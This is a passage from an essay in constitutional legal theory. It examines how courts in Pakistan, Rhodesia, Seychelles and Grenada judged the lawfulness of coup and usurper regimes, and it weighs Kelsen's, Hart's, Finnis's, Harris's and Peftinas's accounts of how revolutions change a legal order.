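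Ayub gave Pakistan a new constitution in 1962 and governed under it until protests drove him out. On 24 March 1969 he wrote to the army's commander, General Yahya Khan, asking him to restore order. The constitution required a departing president to resign to the Speaker of the National Assembly, who would act as president until an election within ninety days. Yahya instead proclaimed martial law, abrogated the constitution, dissolved the assemblies and soon named himself president. In June the High Court at Lahore ruled that he could not move a pending criminal case to a military court. He responded with an order forbidding any court to receive a complaint against the martial law authorities.

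Yahya resigned on 20 December 1971, after his army surrendered in East Pakistan, and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto succeeded him as president and martial law administrator. Within days Bhutto's officials detained Malik Ghulam Jilani under emergency rules that the courts could review. His daughter, Asma Jilani, petitioned the High Court. The day before the hearing, the officials cancelled the order and detained him again under Martial Law Regulation 78, one of Yahya's decrees, which the courts could not review. In February 1972 they used the same regulation to hold Altaf Gauhar, the editor-in-chief of Dawn, whom they had arrested at home at night without a warrant. The High Courts followed Dosso and held that they could not intervene.

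The Supreme Court allowed both appeals on 20 April 1972. Rahman found that Munir had wrongly assumed three things:

- that all jurists accepted Kelsen's theory;
- that any abrupt change counted as a revolution, however short-lived, if nobody had yet opposed it;
- that the international rules on recognising states could settle who held power lawfully at home.

Rahman added that Munir had misread Kelsen. He took Kelsen to mean that a revolution gains validity from the people's habitual submission to it, not merely from its victory.

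Rahman was right that Kelsen required more than a victory, but he also described habitual submission as a sign of "the ultimate will of the people", which Kelsen did not. Yaqub Ali went further, reading Kelsen to mean that a new constitution must express the people's will, usually through chosen representatives. The judges who corrected Munir's reading added a democratic element of their own. Rahman also said that if Pakistan needed a basic norm, it already had one in the Objectives Resolution of 1949, which declares that sovereignty belongs to God and that the people exercise authority as a sacred trust. The Resolution may be a sound foundation for a constitution, but an assembly adopted it, whereas Kelsen's basic norm is an assumption that nobody enacts.

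The stronger parts of the judgment do not rely on Kelsen. Rahman held that martial law exists to help civil authorities restore order and gives a commander no power to abolish the constitution he has sworn to defend. Yahya's soldiers had taken over without firing a shot, the courts had sat throughout, and the civil administration had never stopped working. Ayub's letter authorised Yahya only to restore order. The judges concluded that Yahya had usurped power and that his military rule was "entirely illegal".

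### Condoning some of a usurper's acts

The government's lawyer warned that this would bring chaos. Yahya had ruled for thirty-three months, and people had married, sold land and signed contracts under his regulations. He had also held the 1970 elections, which produced the National Assembly then sitting. When the judges put this to the lawyer who wanted everything struck down, he hesitated.

Rahman's answer was to leave the acts illegal but let some of their effects stand. He called this "condonation and not legitimization", and he would condone:

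- transactions that were past and closed;
- acts that a lawful government could have done under the old constitution;
- acts that tended to promote the good of the people;
- acts needed for the ordinary running of the state, or for the aims of the Objectives Resolution.

He would not condone acts meant to entrench the usurper. He also would not condone acts that seriously impaired citizens' rights, unless they were designed to advance social welfare and national solidarity. That exception, like the category of acts for the good of the people, gives judges wide discretion.

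The detentions failed the test easily. Two existing laws already allowed detention without trial, and the authorities holding Jilani had used one of them before they switched. They switched only to shut out the courts. Rahman declared both detention orders void and directed that the two men be released unless a valid law justified holding them.

Under Munir's approach in Dosso, every decree was law once the coup had succeeded. Condonation, under the 1972 ruling, shifted the burden to anyone relying on a decree, who had to show that it belonged in a category worth saving even though it was not law. This scheme suits a court reviewing a regime that has ended. While a usurper still rules, few transactions are closed, and a judge who upholds the acts needed to run the state helps him govern.

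### A usurper who had already fallen

Yahya was under arrest when the judges condemned him, and the attorney-general hardly defended Dosso, conceding that it encouraged further coups. Rahman was careful to say that the decision did not concern the validity of Bhutto's government, which had inherited its martial law powers from Yahya. Judges who had applied Yahya's regulations while he ruled explained that nobody had asked them to do otherwise. Rahman pointed out that most of the lawyers now attacking martial law had served a martial law regime themselves.

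The ruling carried some risk, though, because the detainees were Bhutto's prisoners and the Supreme Court of Pakistan took away a power that his officials were using. The court also did more than apply the efficacy doctrine to a ruler who had lost power. It held that Yahya's decrees had never been valid, whereas on Munir's theory they would have been valid until he lost control.

Its treatment of Ayub is harder to reconcile with that. Ayub had also come to power through martial law, and he had created the 1962 constitution that Yahya broke. Rahman nevertheless accepted that constitution as law, because the country had by and large accepted it and the courts had given it "unquestioned recognition". Yet when the attorney-general argued that the courts had also applied Yahya's regulations without question, Rahman replied that this did not count, because no judge had consciously considered whether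 they were valid. The real distinction may be that the 1962 constitution had lasted longer and Ayub had been elected under it. If so, the court had kept a version of the efficacy doctrine that required a longer wait and some evidence of consent. According to the headnote on the Nasir Law Site, the same court confirmed in 1977 that its 1972 decision had not made all of Pakistan's successive governments illegal.

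Yaqub Ali was the most candid about the limits of judges' power. He accepted that a usurper who commands the army may silence the courts for a time, and he wanted such a person tried for high treason as soon as "the coercive apparatus" fell from his hands. A general considering a coup could conclude from this, as from Dosso, that he must not lose control.

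## Control that is still contested: Rhodesia

In Rhodesia, unlike in Pakistan and Uganda, a rival government was still trying to restore the old constitution when the judges ruled. The white minority government that declared independence in 1965 controlled the whole country, while Britain refused to accept the loss but would not send troops. The judges had to decide whether a usurper in full control has succeeded while the lawful government is still trying to remove him.

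### Two constitutions and one set of judges

Southern Rhodesia had been a largely self-governing British colony since 1923. Its 1961 constitution kept whites in power but, according to Mahmud, envisaged a gradual move to majority rule. It also included a declaration of rights and allowed appeals to the Privy Council, a committee of senior judges in London. Britain would grant independence only on terms that provided for majority rule, but Prime Minister Ian Smith wanted independence first.

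On 11 November 1965, Smith and his ministers declared independence and issued their own constitution. It dropped the provisions for eventual majority rule, let the legislature amend the protected rights, and abolished appeals to London. The Governor dismissed the ministers that day, but they ignored him. Within a week Britain had passed the Southern Rhodesia Act and made an Order in Council, a form of legislation issued in the monarch's name. The Order declared the new constitution void, suspended the colony's legislature and gave its law-making power to the Queen in Council. Britain relied on economic sanctions to bring the regime down. In January 1966, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Commonwealth leaders that the sanctions would end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months" (Cervenka 1971).

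Both sides wanted the judges to stay. The Governor's instruction to carry on with normal tasks also applied to them, and Smith's constitution treated them as holding office under it. The regime paid their salaries and enforced their orders, but did not make them swear loyalty to its constitution. Britain made no arrangement to pay them, yet in 1967 it appointed one of them, Sir Vincent Quénet, as acting chief justice. A judge could therefore claim authority under either constitution, and his daily work did not show which he had chosen.

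### The High Court: unlawful rulers, enforceable orders

Daniel Madzimbamuto was an African nationalist whom the colony's governments had repeatedly detained or restricted since 1959. Five days before the declaration of independence, the minister of justice, Desmond Lardner-Burke, detained him again under a state of emergency that everyone agreed was lawful. The emergency expired on 4 February 1966, and only the legislature that Britain had suspended could lawfully have approved its renewal. The regime renewed it under its own constitution and kept him in prison. His wife, Stella, asked the High Court to declare the detention unlawful.

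The regime argued that its constitution was valid because it was effective. Failing that, it claimed to be at least the de facto government, ruling in fact, even if it was not the de jure government, with a legal right to rule. In September 1966, Judges Lewis and Goldin held that the constitution and the government were both unlawful. They accepted that a successful revolution could create law in an independent country such as Pakistan, but held that a colony also had to break free of its external sovereign, as the American colonies had done, and that Britain had not given up. Goldin said that a court sitting during the events was "not entitled to speculate concerning the future".

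The two judges upheld Madzimbamuto's detention even though the court had found that the ministers who ordered it held no lawful office. Smith's government was the only effective one, and the judges feared a legal vacuum if they ignored everything it did. Lewis relied on necessity and Goldin on public policy to enforce measures that a lawful government could have taken under the 1961 constitution to keep order. In principle, Peftinas notes, the regime now had to prove that each measure was necessary, but this made little practical difference, and Madzimbamuto stayed in prison.

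### Five appeal judges disagree

The Appellate Division ruled in January 1968. Chief Justice Hugh Beadle asked, in Kelsen's terms, whether the basic norm had changed. He held that the regime was a de facto government because it had effective control, which "seems likely to continue". To be de jure it had to be firmly established, and he could not yet say that it was, because nobody knew whether sanctions would work. Both standards concern the same facts, but a court must be sure that a regime will last to call it de jure, while de facto status requires only that this seem likely.

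Beadle reasoned that the old constitution was no longer effective and the new one was not yet secure, so the country was between basic norms. To resolve this, he drew on an article by the legal scholar J. M. Eekelaar about "splitting" the basic norm. He concluded that the regime, though not the lawful government under the 1961 constitution, could do whatever the previous government could lawfully have done, but had to stay within that constitution until its own was firmly established.

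This compromise had some merit, since it kept the declaration of rights in force against the regime. But Kelsen's basic norm directs jurists to a whole constitution, and under the 1961 constitution ministers held office only as long as the Queen wished. She had dismissed these ministers. *Grundnorm and Constitution* (Hopton, 1978) traces the problem to a confusion between the basic norm and the constitution. Beadle wrote of the regime "setting up" a new basic norm, but a government can set up only a constitution, not the assumption that jurists make about it. Beadle also said that his court drew its authority from the regime's willingness to let it sit, and insisted that the court had not "joined the revolution".

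Jarvis largely agreed with Beadle. Quénet and Macdonald went further and held that the regime was already de jure for internal purposes. Macdonald argued that people living in a state owe obedience to whoever holds sovereign power there "for the time being", and only one government was making and enforcing law in Rhodesia. On this version of the doctrine of efficacy, a lawful government would lose its title as soon as it lost control, even if it was about to win control back.

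The fifth judge, Fieldsend, held that the court could not consider the question, because a court created by a written constitution could not decide that this constitution had disappeared. The court was not, he wrote, a "creature of Frankenstein which once created can turn and destroy its maker". He added that the regime was not even a de facto government, because it had not taken over the courts. Peftinas sees a tension here, since if a court must always follow its founding constitution, the usurper's degree of control should not matter. Fieldsend would still enforce measures that the orderly running of the country required, provided that they did not defeat citizens' rights under the 1961 constitution or help to entrench the usurpation.

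Stella Madzimbamuto won the appeal only because the judges agreed that the regime had detained her husband under a new regulation that was too wide to be valid. Lardner-Burke immediately made another detention order under a narrower regulation, so her husband stayed in prison.

### The Privy Council: no lawful usurper while the contest lasts

She appealed to the Privy Council in London against the finding that the regime had any power to make such orders. The regime did not appear. In July 1968, the Privy Council ruled for her by four to one, and Lord Reid gave the majority's reasons.

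He held that Britain had acquired full sovereignty over the territory in 1923. By convention, Parliament did not legislate on the colony's internal affairs without the colonial government's consent, but this was a political restraint and did not limit Parliament's legal power. The 1965 Act and Order were therefore law in Rhodesia.

He also rejected the label "de facto government". It belonged to international law, where a state may treat one government as ruling a foreign territory and another as entitled to rule it. A court inside the territory has to decide which government is lawful, and there could not be two lawful governments "while each is seeking to prevail over the other". Hahlo, in *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, replied that the term has an older and simpler meaning, a government that rules in fact, and that Smith's government plainly did. Sanctions implied as much,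 since their purpose is to persuade a government to change course. Hahlo is right about the facts, but his definition does not help Beadle. If "de facto" only describes who is in control, it cannot give a minister the legal power to imprison someone.

Lord Reid did not reject the doctrine of efficacy. He acknowledged that many lawful governments began in revolutions, and he saw "no reason to disagree with the results" in Dosso and Matovu, though he would not accept all of their reasoning. He distinguished them because Uganda's new government had no rival, whereas Britain was still taking steps to regain control of Rhodesia and nobody could predict with certainty whether it would succeed. Lord Reid thought the usurper could not be lawful in the meantime, because the legitimate government would then be opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its own rights.

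Kelsen would have accepted that a usurper can become the lawful ruler while the old government is still trying to return. In his example of a republic that succeeds in replacing a monarchy, a deposed king who returned with an army would be a rebel. Lord Reid's argument works only if the old government keeps its legal title for as long as it is genuinely trying to return. That rule is sensible because it gives a usurper no legal advantage for moving quickly, but he did not say how much effort is enough. Britain had ruled out force, and none of its 38 Orders in Council affecting Rhodesia was a law for the colony's ordinary government. If so little effort can preserve a title, an exiled government might keep one for decades by issuing protests.

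Lord Reid rejected the necessity argument because the 1965 Order in Council had transferred the power to make laws to the Queen in Council, so nothing the regime enacted could have legal effect, "no matter how necessary". The Rhodesian judges had cited decisions in which the United States Supreme Court, after the Civil War, upheld everyday acts of the rebel states, such as laws on marriage and property. Lord Reid answered that those decisions settled private claims after the rebellion had ended, and that Congress had passed no equivalent of the 1965 Order.

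Hahlo thought this conclusion would produce legal chaos if anyone acted on it in Rhodesia, and he found it hard to imagine a British court refusing to recognise a Rhodesian divorce. *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"*, a case comment in the McGill Law Journal, reports that an English court did refuse in Adams v. Adams, because the regime had appointed the judge who granted the decree.

### Lord Pearce and the implied mandate

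Lord Pearce agreed that Britain was sovereign and that its courts could not treat rebels as a government. He dissented because he thought Britain had, in effect, authorised the judges to enforce some of the regime's measures. He called this authority an "implied mandate". The idea comes from Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who reasoned that a displaced sovereign would rather have people obey a usurper for a time than see law and the courts collapse. Lord Pearce attached conditions to the mandate much like Fieldsend's.

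Lord Pearce also pointed to evidence of a mandate. The Governor repeated his instruction to maintain law and order, and Britain never withdrew it. Civil servants and police could not do their normal work for more than a few weeks without taking orders from the dismissed ministers. Britain knew this and had provided no other money for hospitals or police. Lord Pearce wrote of the gap between "omnipotence in theory and impotence in fact", and he read the Order in Council as leaving the mandate in force. Madzimbamuto's lawyers argued that there was no necessity, since the regime could give up. Lord Pearce answered that an invading army can always go home too, but its victims still need law in the meantime.

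Lord Pearce is persuasive about marriages and hospitals, but much less so about the detention he was deciding. He reasoned that the detention order did not directly help the usurpation, and that it took away no right Madzimbamuto would otherwise have had, because the lawful government would probably have detained him too. But Smith had declared independence to avoid majority rule, and imprisoning African nationalists helped him avoid it. Lord Pearce conceded that the case might be close to the limits of the mandate.

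### Ndhlovu: the court predicts that sanctions will fail

The Rhodesian judges had begun to side with the regime before the ruling from London. Hopton recounts that in early 1968 they refused to give three condemned men time to appeal to the Privy Council. The Queen reprieved the men, but the Appellate Division held that the power of mercy now belonged to the regime. The regime executed them on 6 March, and Fieldsend resigned.

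After the Privy Council's decision, 32 Africans under sentence of death for bringing arms into the country argued that an unlawful government could not prosecute them. *Rhodesian High Court's Ruling On Constitution*, a September 1968 newspaper article on Papers Past, reports that the trial judge had said Rhodesia's courts were no longer bound by the Privy Council. On 13 September 1968, the Appellate Division dismissed the appeals in *R v. Ndhlovu and Others*, holding that the 1965 constitution was the only valid one and that Smith's government was de jure.

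The judges gave the Privy Council's own ruling as one reason. They said the ruling had made it "legally impossible" to sit under the 1961 constitution without acquiescing in breaches of the Order in Council. They could resign, which might cause chaos, or carry on, but only on the basis that the regime was lawful. By ruling out Beadle's compromise, the Privy Council had also removed the last limits that the 1961 constitution placed on the regime, though the executions in March suggest that those limits were already failing.

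The Appellate Division's other reason was efficacy. It objected that Lord Reid had demanded an unrealistic degree of certainty, but said it could now "predict with certainty that sanctions will not succeed" in overthrowing the government. Because the Privy Council had approved the results in Dosso and Matovu, the judges could cite both cases in support.

### Forecasting from inside the contest

Smith's government controlled Rhodesia in both January and September 1968. By September the judges had changed their view of its future, so they now held a different constitution to be valid. Under such a test, whether a law is valid today depends on whether traders will keep evading an embargo and whether a foreign government will lose patience. A judge can only guess at such things, and if the guess is wrong, the regime may already have executed people based on it.

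The court had little evidence that sanctions would fail. Hopton notes that one appeal judge considered the state of the building trade. Africa Portal's *Rhodesia 1* (2023), an online copy of a paper from about 1969, reports that by May 1968 the country had coped fairly well with the first two stages of sanctions. The United Nations then tried to make them general and compulsory. This means the court was certain that measures only a few months old would fail. Wilson's forecast of a quick collapse had been no better supported.

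Beadle had taken part in failed settlement talks between Wilson and Smith, and according to Fandom's online biography *Sir Hugh Beadle*, Wilson blamed him for not persuading Smith to settle. The court's position mattered more than Beadle's history because its ruling, like the one in Dosso, could strengthen the regime. Sanctions were meant to convince white Rhodesians that independence had no future, and the judges told them that the regime was sure to survive. Hopton observes that the more willing a judge was to recognise the regime, the less effect he said his decision would have. Fieldsend, who refused to recognise the regime, thought its takeover was incomplete while the courts remained independent.

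Goldin's answer was to decide on present facts without predicting the future. This approach favours the old constitution, but judges can establish the facts it depends on. Lord Reid's rule would be easier to apply if judges had to decide only whether the lawful government was still seriously contesting control, not whether it would win.

Smith's government adopted a republican constitution in March 1970. By November 1977 it was announcing plans for internal talks, in a statement reprinted in the Southern Africa Record (1978). A guerrilla war did much to end its rule. In December 1979, after a conference in London, a British governor took charge of the country, which became independent as Zimbabwe under majority rule in April 1980. The judges in Ndhlovu had predicted that sanctions would not overthrow the regime, and sanctions alone did not. But they had considered only sanctions, although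 the case concerned men convicted of bringing in weapons.

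## Whether a revolution ends the legal system: Hart, Finnis and Harris

Suppose a junta abolishes the constitution and issues a new one. The next day, a builder sues a customer who never paid for a roof finished last year. Hardly anyone in the country doubts that the customer owes the money, although they made their contract under a constitution that the junta says no longer exists.

Kelsen explained the survival of the old contract law by saying that the new order tacitly adopts it. A judge has a practical reason to look for a better explanation. If the coup destroyed all the old law, the judge can enforce the builder's contract only as part of the junta's law, and must therefore recognise the junta to get the builder paid. Refusing recognition would leave the judge with no law to apply, and fear of such a vacuum helped persuade Rhodesia's judges to uphold Madzimbamuto's detention. If ordinary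 law survives a coup without the new rulers' help, the judge can order payment and leave open whether the junta can make law.

### Hart: what officials treat as law

Hart agreed with Kelsen that questions about validity must stop somewhere. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced a chain of authority like Kelsen's from an English by-law up to the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. He called this last rule the rule of recognition, meaning the shared practice by which officials identify what counts as law.

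Kelsen's basic norm is an assumption, whereas Hart's rule of recognition is a fact about what people do. The rule is neither valid nor invalid, and Hart thought that calling its validity "assumed" made as little sense as assuming that the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length. Observers can confirm that the rule exists by watching how courts and other officials identify the law. Officials rarely state the rule, but they show that they accept it by using it.

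Hart named two conditions that are together enough for a legal system to exist:

- People generally obey the rules that are valid under the system's ultimate tests.
- Officials accept the rule of recognition, and the rules for changing the law and deciding disputes, as common standards for their own official conduct.

Hart's conditions for a legal system require private citizens to obey the rules, even if only out of fear, and officials to accept them. A court applying these conditions would ask whether the public obeys and whether judges, police and civil servants treat the new constitution as the proper standard for their work.

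Kumar notes that Hart classed revolution with enemy occupation and anarchy as a pathology of legal systems. In such periods the courts may keep using the old tests of validity while the population obeys someone else. Hart thought nobody could fix the exact moment when the old system ended, and nobody should declare it over while it had a considerable chance of being restored. If the old government does return, its law may determine what counted as law in the meantime, and this may differ from what an observer would have reported at the time.

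The day after a coup, there is probably no new rule of recognition for a judge to apply, because one day is too short for officials to settle into a new practice. Once they have settled into one, Hart's account of a revolution is, as he said himself, very much like Kelsen's. The old statutes then rest on a new rule of recognition, which has to mention them specifically.

Hart also argued that one source of law can rank below another without deriving from it. English statutes override precedent, but precedent does not owe its status as law to Parliament's tacit permission. If officials accept precedent as a source in its own right, judge-made contract law does not need a junta's tacit permission to remain law after a coup either.

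The judge is herself one of the officials whose practice she is supposed to observe, so if every official waits to see what the others do, there is no practice to find. Hart accepted that questions about the rule of recognition sometimes have no determinate answer, and that courts that settle such questions get their authority to do so only if others accept the ruling afterwards. That is a fair description, but it gives the judge little guidance on how to rule. At most, it gives her a reason not to announce that a new constitution has taken hold before the practice that would make it law exists.

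### Finnis: made law lasts

Legal systems can separate without any illegality. Britain's Parliament gave India and Pakistan independence by statute in 1947, so the chain of legal authority from London was never broken. On Kelsen's account, Indian law should therefore still be a branch of British law, and Parliament could regain authority over India by repealing the act, which nobody believes. John Finnis, an Oxford legal philosopher, argued in "Revolutions and Continuity of Law" (1973) that, conversely, a legal system can survive a break in the chain.

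According to Peftinas, Finnis's essay relies on a general principle that a law, once validly made, remains valid until the law itself provides for its end. The power to make a rule must exist when the rule is made, but the rule does not lapse if that power later disappears. On this view, the junta's abolition of parliament on Monday stops parliament from making new laws but leaves existing contract law in force.

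Finnis defended the principle on moral grounds, arguing that law has to connect past actions with present duties. Finnis (2011) looked back on this work in *Philosophy of Law* and listed the needs that lasting rules serve. These include fairness over time between people who have already kept the rules for others' benefit and those whose turn has now come. If a coup cancelled a contract after the builder had finished the roof, for example, the customer would get it for free. Lasting rules also provide enough stability to make a risky investment rational.

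Finnis also held that the continuity of a legal system depends on the continuity of the society it serves. Kumar adds that for Finnis the justice of a revolution affects whether it is a legal revolution. A judge who follows Finnis has good grounds to enforce the contract without ruling on the junta. The principle is less help with a detention under one of the junta's decrees, because it protects validly made laws, and the parties dispute whether the decree was validly made.

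Peftinas objects that it is unclear what makes a society the same society. The Ottoman Empire could count as one society or several, depending on whether one goes by rule, religion or origin, and neither answer leads to any conclusion about its laws. Finnis wrote that Rhodesia's judges broke with Britain's Parliament after finding that Rhodesia was in fact a distinct society. Peftinas replies that the break itself is the only evidence for this finding. One could add that a judge who asked what Rhodesian society accepted would have had to decide whether the African majority was part of it.

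The objection is good, but it affects only the claim about society. The builder needs only the principle that law, once made, stays in force, and Finnis's argument from fairness supports this principle without any theory of social identity. Joseph Raz defended a similar principle more simply, arguing that officials already understand law this way.

### Harris: what the basic norm is for

J.W. Harris defended the courts that had used Kelsen's theory. In *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?* (1971), he treated the basic norm as a tool for lawyers who want to describe the law as a consistent whole. In his view, no investigation could show that such a norm exists, and the concept would be useless if someone found a better way to explain how lawyers reason. He therefore asked when lawyers have reason to replace one basic norm with another.

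Harris thought describing the law was worthwhile only if it was socially useful. A textbook on a constitution that no official applies would help nobody, so lawyers have reason to change the basic norm once the new order is effective. According to Peftinas, Harris concluded that Kelsen's theory has some suggestive force for judges too. Harris also distinguished several meanings of "valid". A law may satisfy a higher rule, fit consistently with other laws, work in practice or bind people morally, and a judge who finds a junta's decree valid in one sense has not found it valid in the others.

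On Harris's approach, the judge asks which constitution is effective and treats her own politics as irrelevant. Whether she should stay on the bench is a separate question. Kumar quotes Harris's view that the legal duty to hear the case may give way to "a political duty not to give support to an immoral regime".

Hopton replies that Harris confuses the legal scholar's job with the judge's. Scholars describe the law after the courts have decided which constitution applies, but judges have to make that decision. Harris had also argued that since courts can rule on the limits of their own powers in particular cases, they can rule on the constitution that gives them those powers. Hopton says this does not follow, because the court would be ruling on all its powers at once, including the power to make that ruling.

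Peftinas's view suggests a reply to Hopton's objection. He thinks that judges always rely on descriptions of the law when they develop doctrines, and that a judge who accepts Kelsen's theory as an accurate account of her country's law should accept its consequences. He thinks the theory would deserve this influence because it was true, not because it was useful. This reply works for a regime that has governed for years, but Hopton's objection holds for one that has just taken power, because there is no settled order to describe.

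Harris returned to the subject in 1994 and proposed that lawyers choose the basic norm by "confident predictions" of which constitution would prevail in a conflict. This explains Indian independence, since everyone can predict that Indian officials would ignore an attempt by Westminster to retake the country. But as Peftinas points out, the prediction is safe only because those officials already treat their own parliament as the highest authority. The deciding fact is therefore their present acceptance, which is close to Hart's view. A judge who looks for that acceptance does not have to forecast events as Rhodesia's judges did.

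Peftinas illustrates this with a revolution that nobody could see. A king lets a parliament make all the laws. Years later the parliament declares that the power now belongs to it alone, and the king says nothing. People obey the same laws as before, so their behaviour cannot show whether the king or the parliament is the source of law. To find out, one would have to know who officials think has the authority.

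### Eekelaar and Dias: principles and choices

Other critics of the Rhodesian decisions wanted judges to consider more than control. John Eekelaar, whose earlier article had given Beadle the idea of a split basic norm, argued in 1973 that courts should weigh legal principles. He drew on Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher who held that judges are bound by principles as well as rules. Kumar reports that Eekelaar's list included these:

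- Courts should not let anyone use them as instruments of injustice.
- Nobody should profit from their own wrong.
- People may legitimately disobey an authority that uses its power for improper purposes.
- Government should rest on the consent of the governed, whether or not they can vote.
- Peoples have a right to self-determination, and racial discrimination is unacceptable.
- Necessity may justify an act.
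- It is in the public interest to recognise rulers whose actual control is impregnable.

Eekelaar kept effectiveness as one principle among several, so a court could also consider why the usurpers had acted and how they had behaved. None of these principles would count against enforcing the builder's contract. Most of them would favour a prisoner held under a detention order, and a day-old junta could hardly claim impregnable control.

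A weakness of Eekelaar's list is that its principles conflict and it does not rank them. A judge who sympathised with Smith could have given most weight to public order, while one who opposed him could have given most weight to racial equality. Kumar argues more broadly that agreeing on the sources of law would not end the political argument over what they mean. Eekelaar could reply that judges weigh conflicting principles in ordinary cases too, and that the effectiveness test did not keep politics out of the Rhodesian judgments. His method would at least require a judge who put order first to explain why racial equality mattered less.

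R.W.M. Dias, a Cambridge legal scholar, doubted that judges merely find that a regime is effective. Hopton quotes his remark that "effectiveness is only what the judges choose to regard as such". Dias wrote that the judges in Rhodesia had gradually built up the regime's effectiveness and then treated it as an objective fact. Beadle had compared the end of the 1961 constitution to a murder, since a judge can establish that either has happened without approving of it. If Dias is right, the comparison fails, because the Rhodesian judges helped bring about what they claimed to find, and a judge in a murder trial had no part in the killing.

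Dias thought the judges could have used this power differently. If they had opposed the 1965 constitution on grounds of justice, he suggested, they might have forced the new order to adopt the principle they stood for. So the judge on Tuesday cannot say that the facts leave her no choice, and she may be able to bargain.

Dias overstated the judges' power. Soldiers can annul a ruling, as Nigeria's did, and a court that declared a powerless exile to be the effective ruler would be wrong. But while a regime's control is incomplete, the evidence can support more than one finding, and judges whose approval the regime wants have some influence. Nobody can know whether Rhodesia's judges had enough influence to win a concession on majority rule.

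Dias also wanted to build a moral requirement into the basic norm. Hopton replies that a basic norm cannot be unjust, because it is only an assumption that scholars make. Hopton adds that a constitution can be unjust, and that Kelsen's theory never prevented anyone from condemning one on moral grounds.

### Peftinas: a law of revolutions

Peftinas uses parts of these theories to argue that law can govern revolutions. He starts by arguing that a higher rule sets the conditions for making a lower one, but the lower rule does not depend on it afterwards for its validity. When a legislature repeals a statute, for example, lawyers treat whether the regulations made under it survive as a question of interpretation. Peftinas therefore thinks that Finnis did not need a special principle to preserve old laws, because revolutions do not end them. The French Revolution transformed the state without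 automatically ending the laws it did not target.

Peftinas argues that laws rest on what he calls juristic thinking, a community's shared understanding of what its law is and how it changes. Officials, especially judges, influence it most. Courts also survive a coup as long as the community accepts them. This avoids Munir's difficulty in explaining how a court could rule on the event that ended its own authority.

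On this theory, a revolution changes the constitution if the people making the change claim, openly or by clear implication, to be overriding the constitution, and if the change achieves or preserves what Peftinas calls social equilibrium, a state of peaceful coexistence under the new terms. Without the requirement of a claim, any unconstitutional statute that people had obeyed for years would already have amended the constitution, and no court could strike it down.

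His worked example is a president who dissolves the legislature, abrogates the constitution and makes himself president for life. Someone then sues over a right that only the old constitution protected. The president is plainly claiming to override the constitution, so the judge considers whether resistance has ended. While opposition continues, or it is uncertain whether the new order has taken hold, she must hold that the government is unlawful, or at least not yet lawful. Judges belong to the established constitution, and their default duty is to resist unconstitutional change to it. On this view, the builder gets his money on Tuesday and the junta's decree has no effect, whereas Dosso would have led to the opposite result.

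Peftinas accepts that a new order is lawful even if people stopped resisting out of fear. A junta could therefore become lawful sooner by shooting protesters. He denies that this equates might with right, because every government needs the cooperation of its soldiers, its civil servants and much of the public, and one that relies on coercion alone will be overthrown "sooner or later". He offers little evidence for this political prediction, and "later" may be decades away. The prediction also assumes that rulers need many people to carry out their orders, which may not hold if machines can do the work of officials.

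Peftinas argues that in some countries, standards of legitimacy such as fair representation have become part of how lawyers understand a valid constitution, and that a judge there may require a new regime to meet them. But he observes that most of the judges who added such standards still accepted that control could make a regime lawful if it was widespread and lasted long enough.

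## Popular acceptance as a condition: Seychelles, Grenada, Lesotho and Fiji

Peftinas would treat a new order as lawful even if fear ended the resistance to it. Some judges in small Commonwealth states, however, have held that a usurper makes valid law only if the population accepts his rule, and that obedience out of fear is not acceptance.

A shopkeeper who keeps paying her taxes after a coup may be obeying the new rulers, acquiescing in their rule, accepting them or approving of them, and her payment is the same in each case. She is obeying if she pays only because inspectors would otherwise close the shop. She is acquiescing if she could safely object but lets the matter go. She accepts the new rulers if she regards them as the country's government and thinks people should follow their laws, as most voters do with a government they voted against. She approves of them if she is glad they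 took power, though she may still want the soldiers to hand it back.

Hart's theory requires acceptance only from officials, whereas a test of popular acceptance also requires it from ordinary citizens. Whether citizens accept a regime or obey it out of fear depends on what they would do if refusing were safe. A court cannot observe this and has to infer it, and citizens' silence is evidence of acceptance only if they were free to speak.

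### Seychelles: consent from a quiet country

In June 1977 a coup deposed the government of Seychelles. Its leaders suspended the constitution and made the former prime minister president, with power to legislate by decree. The taxpayer in *Valabhaji v Controller of Taxes* argued that his assessment was void because it rested on one of those decrees. On 11 August 1981 the Seychelles Court of Appeal ruled against him. The court's president, Sir Michael Hogan, called "acceptance, consent or its equivalent" the touchstone. The Fiji Court of Appeal reproduced the passage in *Republic of Fiji v Chandrika Prasad* (2001).

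Hogan thought fair elections were probably the best proof of acceptance, but the elections of 1979 and 1981 were one-party votes, as the Supreme Court of Fiji (2025) noted. He relied instead on four years of stable government with little interruption to ordinary life, and reasoned that obedience could amount to ratification. He said he would have found widespread consent as early as 28 June 1977, less than four weeks after the coup. Munir took about as long to find that Pakistan's coup had succeeded.

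Consent in Hogan's sense excludes very few regimes other than those that met open opposition or barely lasted, like the eight-day government in Cyprus. A ruler who kept businesses running and prevented open criticism would pass, so the requirement added little to the doctrine of efficacy beyond more appealing language.

The Seychelles judges also treated later popular acceptance as making the regime lawful from the start. A lawyer in the case suggested that the regime became lawful only in 1979, when it adopted a constitution after public consultation. Justice Mustafa replied that a coup government is either valid from the start or not valid at all, apart from acts upheld on grounds of necessity. This avoids a gap in the tax law. It also means that someone who refused to pay tax in 1978, when nobody could yet say whether the regime was lawful, was in the wrong because other people later accepted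 the regime.

### Grenada: four conditions

Maurice Bishop overthrew Grenada's government in 1979, suspended the constitution and legislated through "People's Laws". On 19 October 1983 the head of the military took power after Bishop and some of his ministers were killed. American and Caribbean forces invaded six days later. The people charged with the murders argued that the court had no jurisdiction because Bishop's government had created it unlawfully. *Legitimacy, Validity and the Doctrine of Necessity*, an article on the case, explains that the argument also threatened the appeal court hearing it, which the same People's Laws had created.

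In *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1986), the president of that court, Sir J.O.F. Haynes, laid down four conditions for a revolutionary government to become lawful:

- The revolution has succeeded, and the government is firmly established with no rival.
- Its rule is effective, meaning that people by and large obey it.
- They obey because they accept and support it, and not from coercion or fear.
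- The regime does not appear to be oppressive and undemocratic.

The first two conditions are close to Uganda's requirement of effectiveness. Haynes added the others because a regime can meet the first two by force, and he did not want ambitious officers to believe that holding power by arms for a few years would make them lawful. The court itself had to infer popular support from particular facts, such as a majority in an election, a referendum or a poll. It could not rely on a witness's opinion that the regime was popular, however well informed the witness was. The length of time a regime had held power might or might not be enough to show support.

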